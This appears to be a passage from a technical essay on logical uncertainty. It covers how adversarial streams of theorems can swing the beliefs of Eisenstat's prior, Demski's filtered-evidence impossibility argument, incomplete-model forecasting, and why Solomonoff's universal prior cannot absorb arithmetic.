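The statements that arrive can be as complicated as the language allows, and they include the adversary's conditionals. But the reasoner must not learn logical combinations of the arrival events themselves.

Suppose the theorems t1, t2, t3 and so on are going to arrive in that order, and an informant who knows this gives the reasoner some true information in advance: "if A then the first statement will be t1", "if A then the second will be t2", and so on. Let A be undecidable, with A and "not A" weighing 0.1 each. At every step along this stream, the process could have drawn A or "not A" instead of the next theorem, so the chance of getting exactly that theorem is at most 1/1.2, or 5/6. The chance that the first n statements are all as described is therefore at most (5/6)^n. Conditioning on the informant's first n reports gives

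new odds of A = old odds of A × P(the first n statements are t1 to tn, given A),

and the last factor tends to zero. The adversary can then attack "not A" in the same way, using later positions in the sequence. Eisenstat's prior therefore escapes the impossibility result by restricting what the reasoner can observe, as *Radical Probabilism* describes this way out, and a richer set of observables would undo the escape.

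### How far belief can still swing

Two years after describing Eisenstat's prior, Demski published the suspicion that such solutions would be either really dumb or uncomputable. Eisenstat's prior is computable, which leaves open how dumb it is.

One objection is that the bounds are loose for most sentences. The weights sum to 1 and every sentence has some, so there are fewer than fifty pairs in which a sentence and its negation each weigh at least 1%. For every other pair, the bounds allow belief to go below 1% or above 99%. If we lower the weights of A and "not A" from 0.1 to 0.0001 in the example with ten Bs, and give the difference to unrelated sentences, the same ten conditionals bring belief in A below 0.1%. This is about as bad as conditioning on bare truths. The adversary can bring belief back to 1/2 by announcing the ten Bs themselves, and can then push it towards 1 by using other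 theorems with far more weight than A.

The swings cannot go on forever, because only finitely many sentences outweigh A by any given factor and the adversary eventually runs out of them. But a great many sentences may outweigh a light one by that factor. Heavy sentences can also protect light ones. For example, while Z is undecided, belief in "Z or W" is at least the weight of Z, however light "Z or W" is. The reader who raised this objection therefore went slightly too far in concluding that all but finitely many sentences are exposed to swings across nearly the whole range. Still, most sentences do not have such protection against both upward and downward swings.

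The same reader found it unnatural to single out finitely many sentences for protection. Arithmetic has many infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, such as the successive cases of a proof by induction. Any assignment of weights must give nearly all members of such a family very little weight.

Another reader asked whether the reasoner's beliefs mean anything if an adversary can move them anywhere within the bounds. The reply was that the beliefs still come from a coherent distribution over propositionally consistent possibilities, and that each belief converges to a single number even if nobody can prove the sentence. Both points are correct, but the reasoner can't compute how close it is to the limit, so at any time the adversary may still mostly determine its belief in a sentence with low weight. The limit also depends on the choice of weights.

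### Expecting the same lottery forever

The reasoner also never learns how its informant behaves. Suppose an undecidable sentence A and its negation have weights of 0.1 each, and a million theorems arrive without either of them. The reasoner still thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the next statement will be one of the two. Even after a thousand statements in a row that begin with "if A", it does not come to expect another. In the ball pit, someone who believes there are many red balls and is shown only blue ones should suspect that somebody is picking out the blue ones, but this reasoner keeps expecting red balls in the same proportion as before.

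Defenders of the prior replied that the reasoner only has to update as if a lottery were choosing the statements. The statements need not actually be chosen that way, and the convergence proof covers adversarial orders too. One defender admitted that this was a slightly unsatisfying way to defeat the adversary. The bounds hold because the reasoner always expects that X might come next, and a reasoner who learned to predict the stream well would stop expecting it. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski had named weak sequence prediction as one possible drawback of building prediction into a computable prior on logic, and Eisenstat's reasoner has this drawback in full. This does not settle whether a prior that learns patterns could keep the guarantee.

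nostalgebraist objected that the model misdescribes mathematics. What follows from a set of axioms is fixed before anyone notices it, but in Eisenstat's process an open question gets its answer only when a later draw settles it. This is hard to square with how mathematicians reason about, for example, P = NP, the claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Many people think it unlikely because so many of the ways in which it could have been true have failed. nostalgebraist also knew of no way to apply the model, even approximately, to real decisions.

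The bounds make the first of these complaints more precise. As long as P = NP is undecided, no number of failed routes can bring the reasoner's belief in it below its weight. The same limit applies to a misleading series of theorems and to an honest accumulation of evidence, because nothing in the prior distinguishes them. Giving the sentence a very small weight would let honest evidence lower the belief further, but it would let an adversary do the same.

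Finally, propositional consistency is the only rule that governs the draws, so the reasoner cannot discover any others. A theorem-proving program might have output a thousand sentences, all of which later arrived as theorems. A sensible observer would start to trust the program's next output before seeing a proof. Eisenstat's reasoner has no hypothesis that the program is reliable, so it cannot learn this trust from the thousand successes. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* treats both trust in a program and propositional consistency as rules about which lists of sentences are acceptable. Eisenstat's prior is the special case in which propositional consistency is the only rule.

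## Whether a prior that learns patterns can keep the guarantee

Eisenstat's reasoner converges on every stream of statements because it always expects the same lottery, but this also prevents it from learning patterns in the statements. The obvious fix is to give it more hypotheses about where the statements come from. *Radical Probabilism* contains an imaginary dialogue about such fixes between the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and an orthodox Bayesian. The Bayesian says that Laplace's rule of succession works for a coin of any bias. After h heads in n tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. Jeffrey answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. The rule's forecast then swings between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. The Bayesian replies that a good prior should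 have included such patterns, and Jeffrey offers to keep inventing new patterns.

When the evidence consists of statements, a computable reasoner that trusts its informant can learn some patterns and still converge for every stream of evidence. But it must assign probability zero to the informant listing all the theorems of PA.

### Hypotheses about the speaker

The LessWrong topic page *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The orthodox Bayesian treatment is to model how the informant chose what to report, as with the host in the Monty Hall problem. How the informant chose can reverse the conclusion. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a coin is biased two to one towards either heads or tails, and a truthful reporter mentions three heads from ten flips. Starting from even odds, the odds that the coin favours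 heads become 8:1 if the reporter picked those three flips before looking, but 1:16 if the reporter announces every head and no tails. A listener who does not know the reporter's habits needs a hypothesis for each possible habit.

A listener can add such hypotheses to Eisenstat's prior. Suppose it gives that prior 99% of the weight and gives the other 1% to the hypothesis that the speaker recites true sums, such as "2 + 2 = 4", in a fixed order. Under this hypothesis, every true sum is certain, and a fair coin decides every other unanalysed sentence. If the speaker ever departs from the recitation, the hypothesis's probability drops to zero and the listener continues with Eisenstat's prior, which settles. If the speaker never departs from it, the hypothesis's probability approaches 1, and the listener's belief in each sentence approaches the probability that the hypothesis gives it.

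The listener also learns the pattern reasonably fast. In the earlier example, an undecided sentence and its negation had weights of 0.1 each, so the lottery gave any other particular statement a chance of at most 5/6. Each correct line of the recitation therefore multiplies the odds of the new hypothesis by at least 1.2. After 26 lines the hypothesis is more likely than not, and after 51 its probability is above 99%, so the listener is nearly sure of sums that nobody has mentioned yet.

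The same method works for any finite number of speakers, as long as for each speaker some computable prior assigns probability 1 to everything that speaker will ever say. A speaker who lists the theorems of PA fails this condition, because no computable prior assigns probability 1 to all of them.

### Four requirements that conflict

In March 2020 Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argued that no other method can accommodate such a speaker either. Demski kept the argument informal and labelled the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)". It concerns a Bayesian listener who has beliefs about two kinds of proposition: a statement X, and the event that the speaker claims X at time t. The listener cannot meet all four of these requirements:

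- *A rich hypothesis space.* For every computably enumerable set of statements, meaning one that a program can list, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
- *Belief in honesty.* Whenever the event that the speaker claims X at time t has positive probability, the probability of X given that event is 1. The speaker may leave things out but says nothing false.
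- *Minimal consistency.* Every statement X has a negation, and P(X) + P(not X) is at most 1.
- *Computable beliefs.* One algorithm approximates all of the listener's probabilities to any requested accuracy.

Minimal consistency is much weaker than propositional coherence. A minimally consistent listener may even think "A and B" more probable than A.

Taken literally, the first requirement is too strong even for an uncomputable listener, because some of the sets contain both X and "not X". A listener who believed the speaker was honest and heard both would have to be certain of both, which violates minimal consistency. But the proof needs only one set, the theorems of PA.

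### Predicting the next statement

A listener can consider a speaker for every listable set and still compute what each is likely to say next. Some programs run forever without producing another statement, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Demski therefore imagines speakers who stay quiet, or repeat something trivial such as "1 = 1", while a long computation runs.

Speaker k runs program k one step at a time and, at each step, announces the statement the program has just produced, or "1 = 1" if there is none. Apart from this filler, every listable set has a speaker who lists it. Speaker k has weight 2^-k. An algorithm can compute the probability of any sequence of n statements to within 2^-m by running the first m programs for n steps each and adding up the weights of the speakers whose announcements match the sequence. The remaining speakers have a total weight of only 2^-m. Conditioning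 on the statements announced so far then gives a computable forecast of the next one.

Because the speaker is honest, the truth of X depends on more than the next line. If program k ever produces X, then X must be certain given speaker k. Running the program may eventually produce X, but if X has not appeared yet, no algorithm can determine in general whether it ever will.

### The proof

Suppose a listener meets all four requirements and gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is reciting a particular list of the theorems of PA. Suppose also that its other hypotheses together give each line of that list a 50% chance of coming next. Each line that matches the list then doubles the odds that the speaker is reciting it, so after nine lines the odds rise from 1:99 to 512:99, a probability of about 84%.

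The exact numbers do not matter, because the probability of the first n lines tends to the probability of the whole list, which is positive. So if the speaker keeps to the list, the listener's confidence that the rest will follow tends to 1.

Any theorem T appears on some line n of the list, so the listener is at least 84% confident that the speaker will claim T on line n. Given that claim, T has probability 100%. The listener must therefore already give T a probability of at least 84%, even if T is on line 10^100.

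If C is refutable, "not C" is a theorem and so has probability at least 0.84, and minimal consistency then limits the probability of C to at most 0.16. The listener has conditioned on only nine lines, so its beliefs are still computable. The tolerant comparison would therefore output "high" for every theorem and "low" for every refutable sentence, which no algorithm can do.

Demski stops when the listener's confidence passes 50% and then checks which sentences have probabilities above 50%. An algorithm cannot always tell whether a probability is above 50%, but a few more lines provide the margin that the tolerant comparison needs.

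For propositionally coherent listeners, the result also follows from the earlier one about joint probabilities. A listener who trusts the speaker must give all the theorems together at least as much probability as it gives to the event that the speaker lists them all. Every computable prior gives the theorems a joint probability of zero, so if it trusts the speaker, it must also give that event probability zero. Demski's proof requires less logic, because the speaker's list replaces the conjunctions Tn.

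No belief oscillates in this proof. If a listener gives a stream of statements positive probability, its beliefs are sure to settle as it hears that stream, for the same reason that a prior settles if it gives all the theorems a positive joint probability. The beliefs of an uncomputable listener that gave positive probability to every computable stream would therefore settle on all of them. Neither this argument nor Demski's theorem shows what happens on streams with probability zero.

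### Doubting the speaker

Weakening the assumption of perfect honesty does not help much. Suppose the listener gives each new statement a 90% chance of being true, however long the speaker has been talking. Once the listener is 95% sure that the list will continue, it must give every theorem a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and every refutable sentence at most 0.145. Any fixed level of trust above 1/2 leads to the same contradiction after enough lines.

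The listener might instead give perfect honesty only one chance in a thousand. If it has computable probabilities for "the speaker is honest" and for "X, and the speaker is honest", its beliefs conditional on honesty are also computable, and the proof applies to them. So it cannot give perfect honesty any positive probability unless it is certain that an honest speaker would not list the theorems.

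Noise restores computability in a related problem. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) constructs two computable random variables between 0 and 1 such that the distribution of the first given the second encodes the halting problem. The conditional distribution becomes computable if the measurement of the second variable includes independent computable noise with a sufficiently smooth, bounded density. A listener in that construction would have to condition on the exact value of a real number, whereas Demski's listener conditions only on finitely many statements with positive joint probability, which preserves computability even without noise. Adding noise to those statements only lowers the listener's trust in them, and the proof still holds.

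### More ordinary speakers

The proof also works for speakers less peculiar than one who recites the theorems of PA, whom a listener might ignore as too unlikely to meet. For example, a computing service could run all programs in parallel and announce each answer as it comes in, saying "program 17 outputs yes" if the output was yes, or "program 18 does not output yes" if it was no. A listener who trusted the service and expected it to continue would give high probability to "program k outputs yes" whenever the program eventually outputs yes, and low probability whenever it outputs no. These beliefs would solve the consistent guessing problem, which no algorithm can do.

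A reply to Demski's post in 2023 proposed partisan news as a practical example. The outlets belong to two camps, each with some reliable outlets that report selected facts. A reader persuaded by one camp will believe most of its outlets and disbelieve most of the other camp's. The reply concluded that forming rational opinions from such news is numerically intractable and occasionally impossible to compute. One reader asked for a mathematical definition and a proof. Another suggested that the claim would be uninteresting if it followed only from the difficulty of updating on any evidence. The person who had proposed the example answered that approximate updating is fast in a network of beliefs whose probabilities all stay away from 0 and 1, but that with two mutually exclusive belief systems it is hard to determine when to switch from one to the other.

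This example involves a different difficulty. The reader's beliefs remain computable if there are finitely many outlets and questions and the starting probabilities are computable, though the calculation may be very long. An algorithm may be unable to tell which camp is more probable if they are exactly balanced, but this is the same problem as comparing a probability with 1/2, which the tolerant comparison handles.

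### Which requirement causes the trouble

A commenter on Demski's post asked why the listener could not be wrong about what the theorems are. It might be confident that the speaker lists the theorems of PA, yet give a 1% chance to the speaker claiming a theorem T and 99% to "not T". This is impossible if the hypothesis is a particular program, because the program outputs T on a definite line, and the listener must be at least as confident in that line as in the program. Probability theory requires this even if the listener has not yet worked out that the program outputs T.

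The same commenter doubted that honesty was the problem and instead thought it unreasonable to require the listener to already expect every statement the speaker will ever make. The reply was that each requirement is harmless on its own and only the combination is impossible.

Both are right, but about different sets of propositions. Demski's listener has beliefs about what the speaker claims at particular times, and an algorithm can compute those beliefs by running programs for long enough. A listener could also have beliefs about propositions of the form "the speaker will eventually claim X". If it is 84% sure that the speaker will list every theorem and nothing else, it should give this proposition a probability of at least 0.84 when X is a theorem and at most 0.16 when it is not. An algorithm that computed these probabilities could therefore decide which sentences are theorems, and this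 proof does not assume that the speaker is honest. Demski's narrower setting needs honesty to connect the difficulty of predicting everything the speaker will ever claim to the difficulty of judging whether X is true.

The reply defending the post also conceded that, as research, the result would be better presented as a limit on extending Eisenstat's prior to richer kinds of learning. I agree, since the result most directly answers the question of how far that prior can be extended.

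### Learning only part of the pattern

Another commenter traced the difficulty to the word "ever" in the assumption that everything the speaker will ever say is true, and restated the problem as a game. Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions, and she gains a point for each correct answer and loses one for each mistake. Carol tells Alice questions and their answers. If Alice believes Carol is perfectly honest, she may have to search everything Carol will ever say for Bob's question before she can answer it.

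A weaker rule is manageable, namely that Carol's answer to a question is correct if she gives it within 1,000 steps of Bob asking. Alice can look that far ahead if she has a program that simulates Carol. But the rule does not predict which questions Bob will ask, so it is not a complete hypothesis like those in a Bayesian prior. Alice needs to be able to learn a rule that covers only part of what she observes.

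*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives a theory of such rules. An *incomplete model* is a set of probability measures that contains every mixture of its members. For example, the rule that every second bit repeats the bit before it corresponds to the set of all processes that obey it, whatever they do with the other bits. Kosoy proves that, under some technical conditions, for any countable collection of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability one to any of the models that contain the true process. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses everything that the model leaves open.

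Kosoy treats forecasts as prices in a betting market and sets them so that the gamblers as a group make no net profit. The proof shows that such prices exist but leaves aside how much computation they require. For predicting just the next bit with rules of this kind, Kosoy notes a link to the "sleeping experts" of online learning, which are predictors that make forecasts only on some occasions. That setting has a simple algorithm:

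1. Give each rule a weight.
2. At each position, forecast the weighted average of the forecasts of the rules that apply there.
3. When the bit arrives, multiply the weight of each applicable rule by the probability it gave that bit, divided by the probability the average gave it. Leave the other weights alone.

Suppose the copying rule starts with weight 0.1, and a rule that always forecasts a fair coin starts with weight 0.9. At the free positions only the coin rule applies, so the weights do not change. Each correct copy doubles the odds of the copying rule against the coin rule. After ten copies the odds are 1024:9, and the algorithm gives the next copy a probability of 99.6%. The free bits do not affect this probability, even if an adversary or an uncomputable process chooses them.

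Ordinary mixtures of complete hypotheses can fail at this task. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a construction by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that makes Solomonoff's prior M fail on this copying rule. The construction uses M's predictions to choose the free bits so that M's probability for the correct copy is well below 1 infinitely often.

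Kusum studies a predictor that can consult a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle can answer at random in borderline cases where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Access to the oracle lets the predictor include hypotheses built from its own forecasts. One such hypothesis predicts a copy wherever the copying rule applies and agrees with the predictor everywhere else.

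The predictor gives every string of bits at least 2^-(K + C) times the probability that this hypothesis gives it, where K is the length of the shortest program for the rule and C is a constant. Each time the predictor gives a correct copy a probability of 90% or less, the hypothesis's probability for the string grows by a factor of at least 10/9 relative to the predictor's. If K + C is 100, this can happen at most 657 times, because 658 times would give a total factor above 2^100, which the bound rules out. Kusum proves a similar result for rules that only set upper and lower bounds on the probability of the next bit. But this predictor is uncomputable, so it does not help a computable reasoner.

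### The price of stopping short

Once Alice has learned the weaker honesty rule and a simulation of Carol, she can correctly answer any question that Carol has already answered or will answer within 1,000 steps. But suppose Bob asks at step 1 about a question that Carol will answer at step 10,000. The rule does not apply yet, so Alice may give each answer a probability of 1/2. If Bob asks again at step 9,000, the rule applies and she becomes nearly certain. She could have foreseen this change by running her simulation longer.

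A Bayesian's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later. *Radical Probabilism* keeps this requirement even for reasoners who do not update by conditioning, because a bookmaker could otherwise profit from the expected change. A bookmaker who runs Carol's program to step 10,000 could profit from Alice in this way, though one who looks no further ahead than she does could not.

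The commenter also described a version of the game in which Bob and Carol both ask questions and then reveal the answers. Alice can learn that a revealed answer stays correct no matter who asks the question next, since this only requires memory. She can also learn to simulate Carol in real time. But the two rules together imply answers to questions that Carol has not reached yet, and finding those answers could take an unlimited search. Alice can learn each rule without learning their conjunction, whereas a Bayesian who is certain of two things must also be certain of their conjunction.

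One reply's objection was that such an agent "simply can't conceive of perfect honesty". According to the reply, it would be more satisfying if the agent could suspect that Carol is perfectly honest and use manageable approximations to reason about what follows. The agent would then have to change its mind as its calculations progressed, even without a new statement, which logical induction allows but conditioning does not.

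## Solomonoff induction and other universal priors

The priors in the last two sections were all computable. Demski's remark also mentioned Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a general method for predicting sequences of data. It has a strong guarantee when the observations are simple. With logical combinations, it fails for nearly the same reason as the computable priors, even though it is uncomputable. Some other uncomputable priors do succeed with logical combinations.

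### The universal semimeasure M

Imagine a general-purpose computer that reads bits from an input tape and prints bits one after another, with no way to erase them. A fair coin determines each input bit. For any finite string x, M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes this as a sum:

M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

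A program p is minimal if the computer has read exactly p when it prints the last bit of x. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so strings with short programs are the most probable.

An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^-length(p) whenever a program p prints x. The total rises towards M(x), but no algorithm can compute in general how far below M(x) it still is.

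Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). This shortfall makes M a *semimeasure* rather than a probability assignment. M can be approximated from below but not computed, which is possible only because of the shortfall. If the probabilities of all strings of length n summed to exactly 1, an algorithm could find an upper bound on each one by subtracting lower bounds on the others from 1, and so could compute them all.

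There are two ways to turn M into a genuine probability assignment. Solomonoff's normalisation divides M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum to get the predictions for the next bit after x. The other way keeps only the runs on which the computer prints forever and divides by their total probability. The result is called *trimmed M* here. Bienvenu and Porter show that the measure obtained before the division is the largest one that nowhere exceeds M.

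M's most important property is *dominance*. Suppose a computable probability assignment μ has a shortest program of K(μ) bits. Then, for some constant c that does not depend on x or μ,

M(x) ≥ c × 2^-K(μ) × μ(x) for every string x.

This holds because the coin tosses may encode the program for μ, and the computer can then use further tosses to sample from μ. M also dominates every semimeasure that an algorithm can approximate from below. A semimeasure is *universal* if it dominates all of these and can itself be approximated from below. Different computers give different versions of M, but any two differ by at most a constant factor.

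### Solomonoff's theorem

The simplest case is a fixed computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π. Let L be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. M then gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least 2^-L. This probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to the successive bits, so it at least halves whenever M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less. That can happen at most L times, or 100 times for a 100-bit program. M's probability for the correct bit also tends to 1.

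The data may also come from a random source. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable μ generates the bits, and the error at each step is the difference between M's and μ's probabilities that the next bit is 0, then

expected sum of the squared errors ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ) + a constant.

The sum is finite, so with probability one the errors tend to zero. If K(μ) is 100 and we ignore the constant, the sum is at most about 34.7, so M's expected number of errors of 0.1 or more is below 3,500 over the whole infinite sequence. Hutter points out that we cannot tell from such bounds when the errors will occur. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) prove a sharper version, in which the probability of exceeding a similar bound falls exponentially with the size of the excess.

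This guarantee of accurate prediction holds with probability one under the true source, not just under the reasoner's own prior. The source only has to be computable. But the evidence consists of single bits in a fixed order, the simplest possible observables.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable prior can match this guarantee. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) presents a proof that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior that gives every finite string a positive probability, we can build a sequence D one bit at a time. The next bit of D is 1 if the prior probability of a 1, conditional on the bits so far, is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

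An algorithm can use the tolerant comparison to build a sequence D, setting the next bit to 0 if the comparison returns "high" and to 1 if it returns "low". The prior then gives each bit of D a probability of at most 5/8, given the earlier bits. D is computable, yet the prior's predictions never converge to it, and the prior gives the whole sequence probability zero.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. If D starts with a 0, the rule gives a 1 probability 1/3, so the next bit is 1. The rule then gives a 1 probability 1/2, so the next bit is 0. D continues as 010101..., a simple alternating pattern, but the rule's predictions never converge to it. One could amend the prior by mixing in the hypothesis that the data are D, but the amended prior is also computable and has its own diagonal sequence.

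No algorithm can carry out this construction against M, because none can compute M's predictions accurately enough. A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts, would make the construction possible, and M would not learn to predict the resulting sequence. So M learns to predict every computable sequence, but not every limit-computable one.

### Which classes have a universal prior

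For any countable class of priors, a weighted mixture of all its members dominates each of them. The important question is how hard the mixture is to compute, which Hutter answers for several levels of computability. Each cell in the table shows whether some prior of the kind named in its row dominates every prior in the class named in its column.

| Kind of prior | Computable measures | Semimeasures approximable from below | Limit-computable measures |
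|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | no | no | no |
| Semimeasure approximable from below | yes | yes | no |
| Limit-computable measure | yes | yes | no |

The successes in the second row come from M, and those in the third come from Solomonoff's normalisation of M. Hutter proves the failures in the first row by a diagonal argument like Putnam's. The measure that gives probability one to the diagonal sequence D is computable, but the prior gives D probability zero and so does not dominate that measure.

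The same argument applies one level up in the last column. Limit-computable functions are exactly those computable with a halting oracle, so a limit-computable prior has a limit-computable diagonal sequence. Allowing more computing power therefore leaves the same problem at the higher level. Among the classes in the table, only the class of semimeasures approximable from below contains a universal member.

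### Random sequences on which M fails

Solomonoff's theorem allows exceptions with total probability zero, so it leaves open whether M converges on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the source μ. Leonid Levin showed that a sequence is random for μ exactly when, for some constant c, M gives each of its initial parts at most c times the probability that μ does. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, pointed out that a published proof of convergence on all random sequences was incomplete, although Levin's result makes such convergence plausible.

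Hutter and Muchnik then showed that it is false for some universal semimeasures. They start from a universal M and a fair coin, which gives each string of length n probability 2^-n. They build a sequence α one bit at a time. The nth bit is 0 if adding a 0 produces a string to which M gives a probability of at most 2^-n, and 1 otherwise.

*Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) shows that the sequence α is random for the fair coin, in a short proof that also covers other sources. Suppose M assigns the first n − 1 bits of α a probability of at most 2^-(n−1). If the next bit is 0, M assigns the longer string at most 2^-n by construction. If the next bit is 1, M assigns the string ending in 0 more than 2^-n, which leaves less than 2^-n for the string ending in 1. M therefore never assigns an initial part of α more probability than the coin does, so α meets Levin's criterion.

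Hutter and Muchnik next average M with a specially built semimeasure to get a second universal semimeasure. For a non-vanishing fraction of the bits of α, at least one of the two universal semimeasures gives a prediction that differs from 1/2 by more than a fixed margin, so at least one of them fails to converge on α. Saarinen reports that Tor Lattimore and Hutter later proved that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for the fair coin. Saarinen extends both results to other computable sources, provided that the probability of each bit always stays between ε and 1 − ε for some positive ε.

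Hutter had already shown that dominance alone does not guarantee convergence. His example is an equal mixture of two coins, with chances of heads 1/4 and 3/4. On the sequence 010101... (where 1 is heads), the mixture's probability of heads alternates between 1/2 and 3/8, so it converges to neither coin's. Yet the sequence passes Levin's test for both coins when the mixture replaces M. Hutter proves that a mixture of coins converges on all sequences that pass this test exactly when the set of biases has no gaps.

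Computable predictors do not have this problem. Hutter cites Vladimir Vovk's theorem that the predictions of two computable measures converge to each other on any sequence that is random for both. The theorem does not apply to M because M is uncomputable, which is also why Putnam's argument does not apply to it. Hutter and Muchnik restore convergence on every random sequence by mixing only computable measures, or semimeasures close to them, but the mixture that an algorithm can approximate from below is no longer universal. M's failures matter less than they may seem to, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing a sequence on which M fails, but compound observables cause much more trouble.

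### Why M cannot absorb arithmetic

We can apply M to mathematics by numbering the unanalysed sentences and setting the n-th bit to 1 if the n-th sentence is true. Every infinite sequence of bits then represents a truth assignment.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) state in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that M gives probability zero to the sequences that encode completions of PA. This result goes back to Jockusch and Soare's theorem about randomized algorithms. The limiting beliefs of the paper's algorithm give these sequences positive probability, which is consistent with M's universality because those beliefs are harder to define than M.

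A majority vote explains why. Suppose that a computer fed with coin tosses had a positive probability of printing a completion of PA. By the martingale theorem, the probability of this event given the tosses so far tends to 1 whenever the event happens. Some finite run of tosses therefore raises it above 3/4. Now write that run into a program that judges any sentence X as follows:

1. Explore all continuations of the run in parallel.
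2. Stop when at least 3/4 of them, measured by probability, have printed enough bits to settle X.
3. Answer as the majority of these do.

The program always halts, because more than 3/4 of the continuations print a completion. If X is a theorem, all of those continuations make X true. Fewer than 1/4 can disagree, so the majority answer is "true". If X is refutable, the majority answer is "false" for the same reason. The program would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.

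The argument only requires that a computer can generate M's sequences from coin tosses, so M need not be computable. M meets this requirement because it is defined as the output distribution of such a computer.

Bienvenu and Porter also prove a quantitative version, which they find implicit in work by Levin and by Frank Stephan. This version uses the earlier problem of consistently guessing programs' yes-or-no outputs. Their proof builds a program that can refer to its own text and chooses its answers to contradict the guesses M favors. For example, the program sets aside 2,048 questions and computes increasingly tight lower bounds on the total weight that M gives to guesses consistent with its answers so far. Whenever the bound reaches 2^-10, the program picks a question it has not yet answered, finds which answer has more weight among these guesses, and gives the other one.

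Each such move eliminates guesses with a combined weight of at least 2^-11. The total weight is at most 1, so the program needs at most 2,048 moves and never runs out of questions. When it finishes, the guesses that agree with all its answers have a combined weight of at most 2^-10. The same method works for any k in place of 10. For arithmetic, this means an algorithm can, given k, compute a length at which M gives all possible beginnings of a completion a combined weight of at most 2^-k. Bienvenu and Porter call a set with this property *deep*.

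### Trolling a reasoner who uses M

The following conclusion is derived from these results but is not a published theorem. Trimmed M is vulnerable when a reasoner who uses it as a prior conditions on the truth of theorems of PA. Trimmed M never exceeds a constant multiple of M, so it gives the completions of PA probability zero. The theorems therefore have a joint probability of zero, which is the condition that makes a prior vulnerable.

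The adversary can therefore use the same conditional reports as before to push belief in A towards 0 or 1. Trimmed M gives every finite string a positive probability, because some computable sequence begins with that string. So no finite set of theorems reduces the probability of an undecidable sentence or its negation to zero. The adversary can keep reversing direction forever, which can prevent belief in any undecidable sentence from converging.

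A simple program can list the reports that push belief in A towards zero. Timing the reversals requires information about the reasoner's current beliefs that an algorithm may be unable to supply. The oscillating stream may therefore not be computable, but a guarantee for every stream of theorems would still have to cover it.

The derivation does not cover Solomonoff's own normalisation, because that prior can exceed M and the derivation does not limit by how much. It therefore does not show whether that prior gives the completions of PA positive probability.

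M does better if its data are the statements in the order in which they arrive. Suppose a theorem prover prints its results as a stream of bits, and the shortest program for the stream has 1,000 bits. M then gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times. Trimmed M gives the stream positive probability, so its probabilities for what the prover will print also converge. However, an undecidable sentence never appears in the stream, and even perfect predictions of the prover's output would not show whether that sentence is true.

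### An uncomputable prior that escapes

Solomonoff's prior fails because it gives the theorems a joint probability of zero, and some other uncomputable priors do not. With a halting oracle, a prior can even meet the demand for uniform non-dogmatism that Garrabrant and colleagues make, which extends beyond PA to every consistent theory with a computable list of axioms. The construction below is also a derivation:

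1. Go through all programs in order, and treat the sentences that the e-th program prints as the axioms of a theory.
2. Ask the oracle whether a search for a contradiction in this theory would ever halt. If it would, discard the program.
3. Otherwise, go through all sentences in order and accept each one unless the theory and the earlier choices refute it. The oracle can answer this too, because a search for a refutation is a program that either halts or does not. The result is a completion of the theory.
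4. Give this completion the weight 2^-e. At the end, scale up all the weights so that they sum to 1.

Some program lists the axioms of PA, so the theorems of PA have a positive joint probability. The reasoner's beliefs therefore converge on every stream of these theorems, in any order and with any logical combinations included. The same is true of any other consistent theory with a computable list of axioms. Every sentence that logic does not refute starts with positive probability, because the theory with that sentence as its only axiom is consistent.

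The joint probability also limits how many times belief in A can swing. Suppose it rises from at most 1/3 to at least 2/3 as theorems arrive. Conditioning only removes completions, so those that make A true cannot gain weight. They had at most a third of the total weight at the start and have at least two-thirds of it at the end, so the total must have fallen by at least half. The same holds for a swing in the other direction. If the joint probability of PA's theorems is 2^-100, the adversary can cause at most 100 such swings. The bound resembles the one for M on computable sequences, with the negative logarithm of the joint probability in place of the program's length.

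A halting oracle is sufficient but not necessary for the construction. Any solution to the consistent guessing problem is enough, since it yields a completion of each consistent theory in the same way as for PA. If a theory is inconsistent, guessing about its unanalysed sentences one at a time still produces some truth assignment, so no prior consistency check is needed.

In practice, none of this helps a finite reasoner, because the oracle mixture is only limit-computable.

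### The limit that Tarski's theorem sets

The oracle mixture is safe as long as the evidence comes from a theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. An informant who knew every truth of arithmetic, including those that PA cannot prove, could draw on much more. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of true arithmetic sentences. If such a formula existed, one could write a sentence that is true exactly when the formula is false of its code, which is a contradiction.

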